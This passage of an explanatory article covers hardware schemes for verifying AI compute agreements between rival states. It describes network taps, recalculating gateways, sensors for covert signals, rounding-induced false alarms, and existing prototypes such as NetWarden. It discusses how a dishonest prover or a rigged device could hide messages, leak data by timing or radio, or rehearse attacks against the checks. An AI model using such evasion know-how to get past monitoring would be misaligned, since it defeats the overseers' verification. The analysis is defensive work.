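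The verifier would also install sensors to detect secret radio or sound signals from the prover's servers. These sensors would send only an alarm. But each one is another foreign device in the building, and a rigged sensor could pass information to the verifier through the timing of its alarms. The prover would have to check these sensors too, and false alarms would need a separate limit.

An accidental fault can look exactly like an attack. If a hash does not match, the cause might be a Trojan, a dishonest prover, or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya fears that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but that cheats would feel safe if everyone dismissed mismatches as faults. The draft calls for tests of how often equipment fails without tampering, and for an agreed series of investigations that reveal more at each stage,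 but it leaves the details open.

Audits could cause many false alarms because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the total rounds back to 1.00 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. AI chips add huge numbers of values, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the chip handles together. Two machines can therefore produce different answers to the same calculation even when nobody has cheated.

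Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that rerunning a computation on the same hardware with the same settings can already give identical results. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable with little apparent loss of speed. The prover would have to record settings such as the number of requests in each batch.

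The designs offer less protection against sabotage. Both papers describe a malicious verifier mainly as one that tries to steal secrets, and every packet still passes through the gateway. Recalculation lets the prover detect that a device has misbehaved, but it does not keep traffic moving. To do that, the prover needs the same measures as for any in-line device, such as a forwarding circuit that the prover builds and a monitored bypass.

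Passive taps would avoid the problem, but they cannot rewrite headers or change timing, so a dishonest prover would have more places to hide messages. Cankaya, in an earlier note on network taps, expects active devices to be less disruptive on a data centre's outside links than on its internal ones, which carry far more data and tolerate less delay.

An attacker could also build a copy of the equipment and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. Cankaya accepts this, but argues that the attacker would have to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. Open designs make such a copy easier to build, but they also let outside experts look for weaknesses before anyone installs the equipment.

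### What engineers have built

Many of the parts for a tap already exist. Optical splitters are ordinary products, and the German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Researchers have also designed fast hashing circuits for FPGAs, although Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does the hashing for a tap.

The most advanced rewriting device that Cankaya knows of is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University published in 2020. It runs on a programmable network switch and, according to Cankaya and colleagues, can handle a 100-gigabit-per-second link and track 200,000 connections. But NetWarden assumes that one party owns and trusts the switch. Rival states would probably want a purpose-made FPGA that is easier to protect from tampering in the supply chain, and Cankaya writes that nobody has yet wired a rewriting device's logic into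 one.

The complete gateway was at a much earlier stage in April 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. The low speed is not a serious problem, because Python is slow and NetWarden shows that hardware can do similar work much faster. But a software simulation cannot show whether the optical parts block hidden signals or whether a real chip leaks data by radio. Cankaya and colleagues say that the design still needs testing and that specialists in computer and physical security should try to attack it.

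Cankaya's later draft still lists building and attacking the cross-checking system as future work. It also leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and which alarm channel would be safe to use when the two parties' processors disagree. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether passive splitters can work on the fastest links inside a data centre, where each receiver has little light to spare.

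FlexHEG has received more funding than most of these ideas. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024. In early 2025, they found little or no work under way on most of the specific problems they listed.

Cost may not be the main obstacle to building a first gateway. Cankaya's note on taps estimates that equipment for a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the results. They expect that the electronics could then be scaled up by adding more of the same hardware. Such a demonstration would not test the guards, fences and searches that a full data centre would rely on.
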